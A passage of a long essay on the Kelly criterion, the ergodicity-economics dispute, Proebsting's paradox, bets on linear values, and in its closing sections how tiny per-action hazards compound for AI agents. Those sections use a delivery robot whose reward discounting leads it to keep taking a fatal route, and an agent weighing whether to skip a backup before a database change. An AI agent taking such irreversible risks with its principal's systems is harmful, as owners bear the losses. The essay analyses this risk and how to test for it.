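Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), simulated an investor who bets too much, using average American returns on shares and short-term government debt in 3,000 runs of 40 years each. The Kelly strategy required borrowing to hold shares worth about 1.5 times the investor's wealth. Raising the investment from 1.05 to 1.57 times the Kelly amount increased average final wealth about fivefold. But the proportion of runs that finished above the starting 1,000 fell from 93 to 63 percent, and the worst runs ended deep in debt.

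Gamblers also rarely face the same bet repeatedly. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes the conditions for Kelly's result, including repeated presentation of the same games, as impossible to meet in practice. However, Breiman's and Thorp's results cover strategies that change as the odds change, provided that the gambler knows the odds before each bet. Unknown odds are a harder problem, because no formula for the stake can correct an error in the odds it uses.

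Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, argues that the Kelly stake is too large unless the logarithms of returns are normally distributed. In his model, market activity speeds up and slows down at random. For a bet won 53 percent of the time, the Kelly fraction is 6 percent and Thorp's critical fraction is about 12 percent, but Cherubini calculates a ruin threshold of about 8 percent.

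Cherubini's threshold measures something different from Thorp's, because Cherubini averages wealth over the possible speeds of the market and then applies a function that penalizes risk more than the logarithm does. For independent coin bets at known odds, the law of large numbers still applies to logarithms, so a gambler who stakes 8 percent has a positive growth rate of about 0.16 percent a bet and almost surely gets rich. Cherubini's result is better read as an argument for more caution than as proof that Kelly's formula fails to maximize growth.

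### Proebsting's paradox

In an email to Thorp, who published it in 2008, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting described a case in which following the Kelly formula step by step seems to lead to ruin. A gambler is offered 2 to 1 on a fair coin and stakes 25 percent of wealth, as the formula prescribes. Before the toss, someone offers new bets on the same coin at 5 to 1. If those odds had been available from the start, the stake would have been 40 percent. With the first bet in place, however, maximizing expected logarithmic wealth means staking another 22.5 percent, for a total of 47.5 percent.

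The gambler now has more at risk than if they had bet only at the better odds. Thorp extended the example to a series of offers at 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on, with the gambler staking a quarter of the money not yet at risk each time. After five offers, about 76 percent of the gambler's wealth is staked on the same toss, and after ten, about 94 percent. If the offers never stop, the amount at risk approaches everything the gambler owns, with a 50 percent chance of losing it all on a single toss of a fair coin.

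The calculation assumes that each offer is the last, but a gambler who expects better odds should wait for them. If there is a 50 percent chance that a 5 to 1 offer will follow, the best first stake at 2 to 1 is zero. The paradox therefore comes from ignoring later offers and does not contradict the theorems about repeated bets with known odds.

The risk manager Aaron Brown explained the larger total differently. Once the coin pays 5 to 1, nobody would buy the gambler's old 2 to 1 bet at full price. Selling it would lose 12.5 percent of the original wealth, so the gambler is already poorer by that amount. Selling the old bet and staking 40 percent of the remaining 87.5 percent at the new odds gives the same results, win or lose, as keeping the old bet and adding 22.5 percent. On this view, the formula never recommends too large a bet, and the endless series of better offers drains the gambler's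 wealth before the coin is tossed.

The same thing can happen to an investor who keeps buying a share as its price falls. Each purchase looks like a better bargain than the last, and each may stay within a limit on the current value of the holding. But the limit excludes money the investor has already lost, so total losses can far exceed it.

### What people did with a 60 percent coin

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people choose sensible stakes when they know the odds. They gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and 30 minutes to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their money on heads or tails at even money and kept whatever they had at the end, up to a maximum of $250. They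 learned of the maximum only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, someone who always staked between 10 and 20 percent on heads had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21 percent of the actual players did, counting anyone who finished with at least 200 dollars. Another 28 percent went bust, meaning they finished with less than 2 dollars. The players' average payout was 91 dollars, compared with nearly 240 for the simulated strategy.

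The average bet was 15 percent of the player's money, which is below the Kelly fraction, but bet sizes were very erratic. Eighteen players bet everything on one toss, which gave them a 40 percent chance of ruin if they chose heads and 60 percent if they chose tails. Many thought they should bet more after losses, although betting a constant share of one's money means betting less after a loss. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, and nearly half did so more than five times.

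Doubt that the coin was biased does not seem to explain these results, since three-quarters of the players who answered a question about it afterwards believed that it favored heads. The players who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them did little better than break even or double their money.

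The experiment is an imperfect test of rationality. A player who treats 25 dollars as a small part of their total wealth has reason to bet a larger share of it than the Kelly fraction. The hidden maximum also changes the best strategy, since winnings above 250 dollars are worth nothing. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge both points. Neither point justifies betting on tails or explains why so many players went bust when a moderate stake would almost certainly have earned them the maximum.

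The maximum also protected the experimenters from very large payouts. A player staking 20 percent could make about 300 bets in half an hour. Without a maximum, the expected final sum would have been about 3.2 million dollars and the median about 10,500 dollars.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Both Breiman and Thorp assume that money is infinitely divisible, so a gambler who has lost almost everything can still stake a fifth of what is left. In practice there is usually a minimum bet, which makes complete ruin possible again. Thorp notes that the chance of ruin is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting wealth. The assumption matters little for most betting and investing.

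Some decisions don't allow a smaller stake. A company can put 2 percent of its money into a risky venture, but an agent with access to the company's only customer database either runs a command that might erase it or doesn't. If the company could not survive losing the database, the agent can stake only the whole company or nothing.

The Kelly rule never recommends staking everything on a bet that can lose it. Even for a bet won 99 percent of the time at even money, as Ziemba and MacLean point out, the Kelly fraction is 98 percent. The remaining 2 percent matters because logarithmic utility assigns a value of minus infinity to zero wealth. Suppose an action adds a share g to wealth but has a probability h of total loss. The expected change in logarithmic utility is

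(1 − h) log(1 + g) + h × (−∞).

This is minus infinity for every h above zero, however large the gain. Someone with logarithmic utility must therefore refuse the action even if the chance of total loss is one in a billion.

Such a strict rule gives little guidance in practice, because every real option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of total loss. Applied literally, the rule scores them all at minus infinity, so it cannot rank a careful procedure with a one-in-a-billion chance of total loss above a reckless one with a one-in-two chance.

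The result also depends heavily on whether a loss is total. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing all but a millionth of one's wealth reduces expected logarithmic utility by only about 0.000000014, and a 0.0000014 percent gain in wealth offsets it. If the same event also takes the last millionth, no gain is large enough to compensate. Few companies could say in advance which of the two losses they face.

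## The dispute over growth rates and expected value

Bernoulli used the logarithm of wealth to represent what money is worth to people, while Kelly used it because repeated results compound. Ole Peters and his colleagues argue that Kelly's reason is the right one for anyone who makes decisions alone and over time, and that economists have mistaken an effect of time for a fact about psychology. They call their programme ergodicity economics. Many economists think it rests on a misunderstanding.

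### What Peters claims

In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters starts with choices that involve no chance. If one job pays $12,000 a year and another pays $2,000 a month, the second pays better, even though 2,000 is the smaller number, because the money comes in at a faster rate. For two savings accounts, one paying 4 percent a year and the other 1 percent a month, the rate to compare is the change in the logarithm of wealth per unit of time, because interest compounds.

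Peters treats gambles in the same way. If a gamble adds or subtracts fixed sums, the change in dollars per round is ergodic, so the choice with the highest expected gain also gains most over time. Peters and Gell-Mann call the rule of choosing the highest expected gain "Huygens' Criterion". If a gamble multiplies wealth, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. Someone who always wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible will therefore look bold when betting fixed sums and cautious when betting percentages. Peters suggests that people who seem to differ in their attitudes to risk may differ mainly in their circumstances.

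Peters mainly criticizes expected utility theory, in which a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, or usefulness to them. He objects that expected utility is still an average over imagined copies of the person. Replacing money with its utility does not help, he argues, because a person receives neither the money nor the utility of those copies.

Peters presents growth maximization as a null model, a simple starting point that later work can refine. He and Gell-Mann have also made the stronger claim that maximizing the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity "cannot be considered rational". Most of the dispute is about this claim. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, quotes it and reports finding no justification for it after skimming the paper.

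### From wealth to utility and back

Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, state the growth rule precisely. Suppose someone must choose between two ways for wealth to develop, x and x*. The rule favours x if, after a long enough wait, x has almost certainly gained more:

P(Δx > Δx*) > 1 − ε

for every ε above zero, however small.

Applying the rule means finding a function v(x) of wealth x whose changes have the same distribution in every period and do not depend on earlier changes. By the law of large numbers, the average change in v converges to its expected value, so the option with the highest expected change in v yields the most wealth in the long run. The function v is wealth itself if wealth changes by fixed sums, and the logarithm of wealth if it changes by percentages. Anyone who follows the rule behaves exactly like a person who maximizes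 expected utility with v as their utility function.

Peters and Adamou also work in the other direction, from a utility function to the kind of wealth it would suit. They let utility follow a random walk with a steady drift and translate its steps into dollars. Economists often use the family of functions

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

with ln x taking the place of the formula when η is 1. The number η measures aversion to risk. For this family, the random part of each change in wealth turns out to be proportional to x^η.

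| η | Utility function | Size of random changes at $10,000, compared with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | The same |
| 1/2 | Square root | 10 times larger |
| 1 | Logarithm | 100 times larger |

The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root as a utility function in a letter of 1728. An economist would say that someone who acts on it mildly dislikes risk. Peters and Adamou would say that the person believes their wealth fluctuates in proportion to its square root and is acting sensibly given that belief.

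Not every kind of wealth has a matching utility function. Suppose wealth x grows by a(x) per unit of time on average, with random fluctuations of size b(x). In Peters and Adamou's framework, a match exists only if

a(x) = b(x)(c + b′(x)/2)

for some constant c. A household whose savings earn interest, and whose income varies by fixed sums, fails this test. Its fluctuations do not depend on its wealth, so b is constant and the formula requires a constant average gain. But interest makes the average gain rise with wealth. Peters and Adamou want to derive utility from people's circumstances instead of their personalities, and for this fairly ordinary household the circumstances do not supply a utility function.

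### Almost surely ahead

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to growth maximization long before Peters took it up. In 1974, he and Robert Merton argued that it was a mistake to hope it would provide "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action" (quoted in Toda, 2023, *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*). Samuelson made the case again in a 1979 article. He granted that a growth maximizer will almost surely end up ahead of people who bet differently, but argued that, however long the betting lasts, this does not make growth maximization the best strategy for every taste for risk.

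His point is easy to check for a gambler with square-root utility. At even money, if each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q, a gambler from the family above does best to stake the share f for which

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/η).

For a bet that wins 60 percent of the time, this gives 38.5 percent of wealth when η is 1/2, almost twice the Kelly fraction of 20 percent. The gambler's expected utility after n rounds is proportional to

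(p√(1 + f) + q√(1 − f))ⁿ.

The stake that maximizes the expression in brackets also maximizes its hundredth or millionth power, so a longer horizon gives this gambler no reason to move towards the Kelly stake.

Suppose a Kelly gambler bets on the same coin. The Kelly gambler has an 82 percent chance of being ahead of the square-root gambler after 100 rounds, and a 99.9 percent chance after 1,000. Given what he values, the square-root gambler is still right to keep staking 38.5 percent. Over 100 rounds, he values his own stake as highly as a guaranteed 50-fold increase in wealth and the Kelly stake only as highly as a guaranteed 20-fold increase, and the gap widens with every round. Breiman's theorem about the Kelly strategy concerns how often one gambler is ahead of another, but the square-root gambler also cares about the size of the lead. On a few paths with unusually many wins, he is so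 far ahead that those paths dominate his average, even when he averages the square root of wealth.

Most people would find his tastes extreme, since his wealth typically grows by only 0.1 percent a round. But the Kelly stake can also be too bold for a more cautious gambler. If his η is 2, his best stake is about 10 percent, and his wealth typically grows by 1.5 percent a round, compared with 2 percent at the Kelly stake. He gives up some growth to avoid the deep losses that Kelly gamblers suffer along the way.

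The cautious gambler is also a counterexample to Peters and Adamou's claim that someone who maximizes expected utility "is guaranteed (with probability one) to lose actual utility over time" unless the person's utility function is v. The claim is true of a person with linear utility who repeatedly stakes everything on the coin game that adds 50 percent or takes 40. But the cautious gambler, whose utility function is not v, almost surely becomes rich and gains utility over time. The cautious gambler does fall behind a Kelly gambler, but Samuelson argued that this need not matter.

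William Ziemba, a leading advocate of the Kelly rule, published a response to Samuelson's papers and letters in 2016. He did not contest the theorem that the rule maximizes expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, but defended the rule for its practical properties. He recommended fractional Kelly stakes to investors who want less risk. Fractional Kelly is a good answer for the cautious gambler, whose 10 percent stake is almost exactly half Kelly, but not for the gambler who wants to stake 38.5 percent.

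Peters also objects that expected utility theory places almost no limits on the utility function, so an economist can explain nearly any choice by inventing a suitable preference. This is a reasonable criticism of utility as an explanation of behaviour, but it gives someone who has thought about the odds and really has that preference no reason to change their mind.

### Whether expected utility assumes anything about time

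Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the idea that expected utility involves parallel copies of a person. The theory ranks probability distributions, and it applies just as well to a one-time choice, such as whether to have an operation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1944 from conditions for consistent preferences. One condition is that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. They proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This average is a score for ranking options and doesn't have to be an outcome that anyone receives.

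Doctor and colleagues correctly add that Peters's theory assumes ergodicity and expected utility theory does not. Peters and Adamou themselves list the ergodicity of the growth rate as a condition for the two theories to match, and time does not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof. Peters's criticism does apply to people who misuse expected utility theory by treating an expected value as a forecast of what will happen to one person, as some textbooks have done.

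To show that the growth rule can lead to terrible choices, Doctor and colleagues describe someone with $10,000 who must choose between two processes for three rounds.

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, with certainty.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99 percent. Otherwise it multiplies wealth by 10^(−200,000), which is as good as losing everything.

Growth is easiest to measure here in powers of ten. Process A loses three powers of ten a round. Process B gains one almost every time but has a 0.01 percent chance of losing 200,000, so its average is

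0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19.

Process A therefore has the higher growth rate, but almost everyone would choose process B. After three rounds, A is certain to leave a thousandth of a cent, while B leaves 10 million dollars with a probability of 99.97 percent.

Peters (2020) replied in the same journal. He and Adamou have since stated the growth rule precisely. In that version, it implies an advantage only after a long enough wait, so the result after three rounds does not contradict it. In this example, however, the wait is absurdly long. Process A is unlikely to be ahead until B has had its disaster, which becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900 rounds. By then, A has reduced the $10,000 to a fraction of a dollar with more than 20,000 zeros after the decimal point.

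A defender could also object that both processes are ruinous in the long run and a sensible person would refuse both. But the difficulty remains if process A becomes a safe investment that pays 1 percent a round. Three rounds of A then give $10,303, and most people would still prefer a 99.97 percent chance of $10 million. Over 10,000 rounds, B has a 63 percent chance of disaster and A turns $10,000 into more than 10^47 dollars, so a cautious person might well switch to A. A comparison of growth rates favours A in both cases because it does not depend on the number of rounds.

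Doctor and colleagues also point out that people care about more than how much money they have at the end. They spend it throughout their lives, need more of it while raising children, and want to avoid months with very little. A single growth rate cannot capture all this.

The argument continued in *Econ Journal Watch*. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call ergodicity economics "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Peters and eight co-authors (2023), replying in the same issue, accuse Ford and Kay of thinking that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and insist that the uncertainty is large. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*,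 answer that Hulme and colleagues misread them and that the original criticism still stands.

As rounds accumulate, the growth rate becomes nearly certain, but final wealth becomes more uncertain. In the coin game that raises wealth by 50 percent or cuts it by 40 percent, the growth rate after 1,000 rounds is about −0.053, with a standard deviation of only 0.014. Yet a difference of one standard deviation multiplies or divides final wealth by about two million. A person who cares about how much money they end up with therefore still faces great uncertainty, and needs some way to weigh a small chance of a fortune against a large chance of very little.

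### Can experiments decide?

Toda, an economist, makes a harsher charge, that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it has produced few predictions that anyone could prove wrong. His own main example weakens the charge. He considers an investor who divides money between shares with expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset that pays r. Growth maximization means holding the share

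(μ − r)/σ²

of wealth in shares. Expected utility theory gives the same expression divided by the investor's risk aversion. If shares return 8 percent with a volatility of 20 percent and the safe asset pays 2 percent, the growth maximizer borrows to hold 150 percent of their wealth in shares. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 holds 50 percent. Toda accepts that both predictions are testable, and the growth maximizer's is the more exact, because nobody can observe risk aversion directly.

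Toda makes a stronger objection with the example of a person who earns a salary, lives for three periods, and must decide how much to spend and invest in each. A competent economics student could solve this problem for any given utility function, but Toda doubts that growth maximization can solve it. The example shows that the theory is incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being untestable.

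Peters and Adamou predict, as standard theory does not, that people's apparent risk aversion should rise from 0 to 1 when they move from gambles with fixed sums to gambles with percentages. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Copenhagen. Each participant came on two days and started each day with 1,000 kroner, about 155 dollars. They first learned how nine abstract images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other each multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images, without seeing the outcomes. Each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of being the outcome. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the results to the participant's money.

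The researchers analysed results from 18 people, excluding one who fell asleep and one who did not learn the images. The most likely value of risk aversion was 0.15 with fixed sums and 1.15 with percentages. Every participant was more risk-averse with percentages, by an average of 1.00, the predicted amount.

The raw choices fit the theory less well. In 25 of each day's 312 choices, linear and logarithmic utility favored different options. In those choices, participants took the logarithmic option 72 percent of the time with percentages and 49 percent of the time with fixed sums. They were clearly more cautious with percentages, but they showed no preference for the linear option with fixed sums, where it maximized growth.

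Doctor and colleagues criticized an early version of the study. Participants received only the final sum, so expected utility theory should apply to that sum and not to each gamble separately. The experimenters also kept final payments between 0 and 4,000 kroner by replacing sequences that went outside that range. People also find it harder to foresee the effect of repeated multiplication than of repeated addition, and since most people dislike unclear odds, that difficulty alone could make them more cautious. Doctor and colleagues add that economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory, so one more violation would not overturn economics.

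In a separate study, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people what they would choose in various gambles. Respondents were more cautious with percentages only under time pressure.

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and repeated the Copenhagen experiment with changes meant to address the criticisms. Participants could see their wealth at all times, each choice changed it immediately, and their pay was proportional to the final amount. Of the 68 participants, 58 met the inclusion criteria, and all 58 were more cautious when gambles changed their wealth by percentages than when they changed it by fixed sums. Their risk aversion was much closer to the predicted values of 0 and 1 than to any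 single value for both sessions. Peters is a co-author, so a replication by a group with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence.

Circumstances had a large effect, but the same data contain evidence that personality mattered too. People who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

It is less clear why participants changed their behaviour. In Meder and colleagues' experiment, the nine sums were equally spaced in dollars and the nine factors were equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. Someone who ranked the images from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and chose the pair with the higher total rank would therefore look like a perfect growth maximizer on both days, without thinking about growth. Skjold and colleagues used values with nearly the same spacing. In their percentage session, the best and worst images multiply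 wealth by 2.164 and 0.427, and the fourth and fifth best by 1.184 and 1.006. The middling pair has a total rank of 11, compared with 10 for the extreme pair. It also has the higher growth rate, although the extreme pair has the higher expected value. Skjold and colleagues rule out some simple habits, such as staying with the same side of the screen, but these do not include adding up ranks. An experiment with unevenly spaced values could separate that rule from growth maximization.

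Even a perfect experiment would only show how people choose. If everyone maximized growth, Samuelson's gambler with square-root utility would be unusual, but he would not be making a mistake.

### People who value every unit equally

Some people think their values are linear in resources. A donor may reason that 2,000 dollars protects twice as many children from malaria as 1,000 dollars, and that the additional children matter as much as the first. Two 2021 essays on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether such a person has any reason to follow the Kelly rule. One argued that the rule's long-run advantages do not depend on the bettor's utility function. In reply, Abram Demski argued that those advantages are only worth pursuing for someone with something like logarithmic utility. Both points are compatible with the theorems. A linear bettor who follows the Kelly rule will almost surely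 overtake one who stakes everything, but will have lower expected wealth at every fixed horizon.

A linear bettor with no deadline has no best plan. Each further round of staking everything on the 60 percent bet raises expected wealth, so whenever the bettor plans to stop, stopping one round later is better. But never stopping, which is the limit of these successively better plans, is the worst plan because it almost surely leaves the bettor with nothing.

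For a small donor, linear and logarithmic values can lead to nearly the same bets. Suppose a donor has 1 million dollars, a cause has 100 million in all, and the good done depends on the logarithm of the total. For a single even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20 percent of the total, or 20 million, so the donor should stake the whole million. The bets diverge as the donor's share grows. After five wins in a row, the donor would have 32 million of the total 131 million, and the same calculation gives a stake of about 26 million. The bets also diverge if all the donors to the cause make the same bet, because then the whole 131 million is at risk.

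This defence does not apply when the stake is everything there is. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing, provided that the second Earth would not have come about anyway. Cowen suggested that this would lead to certain destruction. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

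After ten rounds of this game, the expected number of Earths is 1.02^10, or about 1.22, and the chance that any remain is about one in 840. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion mentions a version with better odds, a 90 percent chance of doubling the world's happiness. After ten rounds of that version, the expected value is 357 times the starting amount, and the chance that anything is left is 35 percent. After 44 rounds that chance is below 1 percent. Bankman-Fried's mathematics was correct, and he accepted what it implies for someone with linear values. Most people who hear his answer take it as a reason to doubt those values.

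FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Neither event tests the theory, because a person can value money linearly without taking it from customers.

Real bets have a limit that Cowen's game lacks, because someone has to pay the winner. *Meetup Notes*, an account of a reading group's discussion of Peters's work, considers whether a casino could bankrupt a linear player by offering only favourable bets. The group thought it obvious that a casino with unlimited money could. A casino with a finite sum H is more restricted. A player who starts with w can never have more than w + H, and the player's expected wealth never falls below w, since every bet is favourable. If the chance of bankruptcy is P, then

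w ≤ (1 − P)(w + H), so P ≤ H/(w + H).

If the bets favour the player, a casino with nine times the player's money can bankrupt the player with a probability of at most 90 percent. For that limit to be 99.9 percent, the casino would need 999 times the player's money. Favourable bets can therefore make a linear player's ruin nearly certain only if the player also has a chance of winning an enormous multiple of their wealth.

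The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the difficulty also arises when values are not linear. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9 percent. Each further trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and dies that night. Each trade looked better than keeping the previous ticket, but the whole series gave up a certain year of life for almost no chance of survival.

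Beckstead and Thomas find only three responses, none of them comfortable. The first, which they call recklessness, is to accept the whole series. The second, which they call timidity, is to refuse at some point, which means that beyond a certain prize no increase, however vast, makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The third is to deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement, which allows preferences to form a cycle.

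Logarithmic utility does not avoid the choice. If the value of a ticket is the logarithm of one plus the number of years it gives, the person stops after about 999 trades, with a 37 percent chance of living at all. If the devil raised the prizes faster, this person too could keep trading until death was nearly certain. Only a utility function with an upper limit always stops the series, and accepting such a limit is a form of timidity. The growth rule also stops the series, because it treats zero as infinitely bad, but it does so at the first trade. Someone following it would choose one certain year over a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, even if the trade were offered only once.

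### What the theorems leave open

Peters observes that nobody lives through the average of many copies. This is a good argument against using an expected value as a forecast for one person, but not against using it to rank options, because a ranking does not have to describe what will happen. Kelly's and Breiman's theorems do not establish whether a rare, enormous success can make up for near-certain failure, or whether one should prefer the strategy that almost surely comes out ahead, because these are questions about value.

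Much of the practical disagreement is about facts. Before settling their attitude to risk, people can ask how many times they will face the gamble, whether their gains compound, and whether the other side could really pay. In Doctor and colleagues' example, the number of rounds alone could determine which process a cautious person should choose. At a casino, the casino's bank balance limits the danger to a bettor who values money linearly. Someone who knows all this and still prefers a one-in-840 chance of a thousand Earths to the certainty of one has made no mathematical error, but other people who live on the one Earth may still object to the bet.

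## A small chance of fatal failure repeated many times

Few real decisions resemble a game with a 49 percent chance of destroying the Earth. An AI agent that deletes files, sends payments or reconfigures live systems more often faces a tiny chance of disaster on each action, and takes a great many actions. Suppose every action has the same hazard h, and the actions are independent. The agent survives one action with probability 1 − h, and n actions with probability

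(1 − h)^n.

For small h this is close to e^(−hn), so the chance of ruin depends almost entirely on the product hn.

| Hazard per action | Ruin within 100 actions | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

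As long as the total risk stays small, the risks of individual actions add up, so an agent that works ten times as fast must have a tenth of the risk per action to keep the same risk per day.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Baumann and colleagues give their delivery robot a choice of routes. It earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A direct trip therefore earns about 89 points on average, and a safe trip earns 80.

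Baumann and colleagues conclude that the safe route earns more in the long run. To see how long that run is, add up the expected rewards. A robot that always goes direct earns 90 points on each trip it survives, so its expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n),

compared with 80n on the safe route. After 22 trips the direct route is still ahead, by 1,767 points to 1,760. After 23 it is behind, by 1,839 to 1,840. However long the robot keeps going, its expected total on the direct route never exceeds 8,910 points, which the safe route passes on trip 112.

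Comparing the routes by number of trips is unfair to the direct one, though, because a direct trip takes half the time. If both robots work for the same number of time steps, the safe route's expected total catches up only after about 190 direct trips. By then there is an 85 percent chance that the crowd has destroyed the robot on the direct route. The expected totals are nearly equal because a robot that survives the direct route has earned 17,100 points, more than twice the safe robot's 7,600.

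### How much a risk has to pay

The robot doesn't have to choose one route for good. Let V be the expected value of everything still to come if the robot survives the present trip. A safe action that earns s is worth s + V. A risky action with an expected immediate reward of r is worth r + (1 − h)V, because the future arrives only if the agent survives. The risky action is better if

r − s > hV.

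The extra gain must exceed the hazard times V, the value of the remaining future. Someone who thinks ruin does harm beyond the lost income can add that harm to V.

For the robot, the extra gain is 9.1 points and the hazard is 0.01, so the direct route is worth taking only when the remaining future is worth less than 910 points. That means the last 11 deliveries if the number of deliveries is fixed, or roughly the last 800 time steps if the amount of time is fixed, since the time saved on each trip can go into more deliveries. By the same rule, the player of the one-in-six game should switch to the deadly option for the last twelve rounds.

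Suppose an agent could save a company 100 dollars by skipping a backup before changing a database, and the company's future is worth 10 million dollars. The saving justifies the risk only if the chance of destroying the company is below one in 100,000. If the company grows until its future is worth 100 million dollars, the limit for the same command and saving falls to one in a million.

The rule also shows why risk becomes attractive near the end of a horizon. An agent whose task finishes tonight has almost no future of its own to lose, but its principal may have decades, so V has to be the value of the principal's future. If the principal can replace the robot for 500 points, losing it is an expense rather than ruin. The expected loss on the direct route is then only five points a trip, and the route is well worth taking.

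A constant hazard h reduces the value of future rewards in the same way as a discount rate of h per risky action. A reward that arrives after k more risky actions counts for (1 − h)^k of its face value. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually add a separate discount, multiplying each reward by a factor γ below one for every step of delay. Baumann and colleagues leave open how this practice relates to ergodicity.

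Discounting can lead the robot to keep taking a fatal risk. If γ is the discount factor per trip, an endless series of later safe trips is worth 80γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 910 points whenever γ is below about 0.92. A robot with a factor of 0.9 per trip would take the direct route every time and almost surely suffer a fatal failure in the crowd, while correctly maximizing the objective its designers gave it. Even a factor of 0.99 per time step compounds to 0.82 over the 20 steps of a safe trip, which is also below the 0.92 threshold.

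### When the hazard falls

Taleb and colleagues' warning that repeated exposure leads to certain ruin assumes that the hazard doesn't shrink. If the hazard of the k-th action is h_k, the chance of surviving n actions is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_n).

If no hazard equals one, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum of all the hazards is finite. This is because the logarithm of 1 − h_k is close to −h_k for small hazards, so the product of the terms 1 − h_k is zero exactly when the sum is infinite.

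Two agents both begin with a 1 percent hazard. The first has a hazard of 0.01/k at its k-th action, so its hundredth action carries a risk of one in 10,000. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so eventual ruin has probability 1. The second has a hazard of 0.01/k² at its k-th action, and these hazards sum to 0.0164. Its chance of surviving forever is sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), or 98.4 percent.

The first agent will almost surely be ruined eventually, but its chance of ruin is only 9 percent after 10,000 actions and 13 percent after a million, and it reaches one half only after about 7 × 10^29 actions. The chance of ruin over the planned number of actions is therefore far more useful to an owner than whether ruin is certain in the limit.

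A hazard can fall because an agent learns, or because its owner repairs weaknesses after near misses. It can also appear to fall across a group of deployments when none of them has become safer. Suppose one deployment in a hundred has a hazard of 1 in 100, perhaps because of a dangerous configuration, and the other 99 have none. The average hazard at the start is 1 in 10,000. Over time the dangerous deployments fail and drop out, so the failure rate among the survivors approaches zero.

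Such differences also change the chance of ruin. For an owner who doesn't know which kind of deployment they have, it is 1 percent over 10,000 actions, rather than the 63 percent in the table. In general, for the same average hazard, a mixture of safe and dangerous deployments is more likely to survive than a uniform group. The mixture is also easier to test, because a dangerous deployment in this example has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500 trial actions.

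### Three million trials without a failure

Testing is much harder when the hazard is low and uniform. To keep the chance of ruin below 1 percent over 10,000 actions, the hazard has to be about one in a million or less. If N independent trials produce no failure, a tester can reject a hazard of h at 95 percent confidence when (1 − h)^N is below 0.05. For small h this requires

N ≈ 3/h,

or about three million trials. At one trial every ten seconds, that takes most of a year. A test plan that tolerates a single failure needs about 4.7 million.

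Shorter tests support only weak conclusions. Suppose a company tests an agent for 10,000 actions, sees no failure, and then deploys it for another 10,000. At 95 percent confidence, the company can rule out only failure rates high enough to make ruin during the deployment more than 95 percent likely. Most agents with such a record are probably far safer than that, but the evidence for this has to come from outside the test, such as from knowledge of how the agent works or what it has permission to do.

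The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real work and that the agent stays the same. A new version of the underlying model may have a different hazard, so trials of the old version are not enough to establish it. Because a failure could destroy a real company, the three million trials have to take place in a copy, where the agent may meet fewer surprises.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

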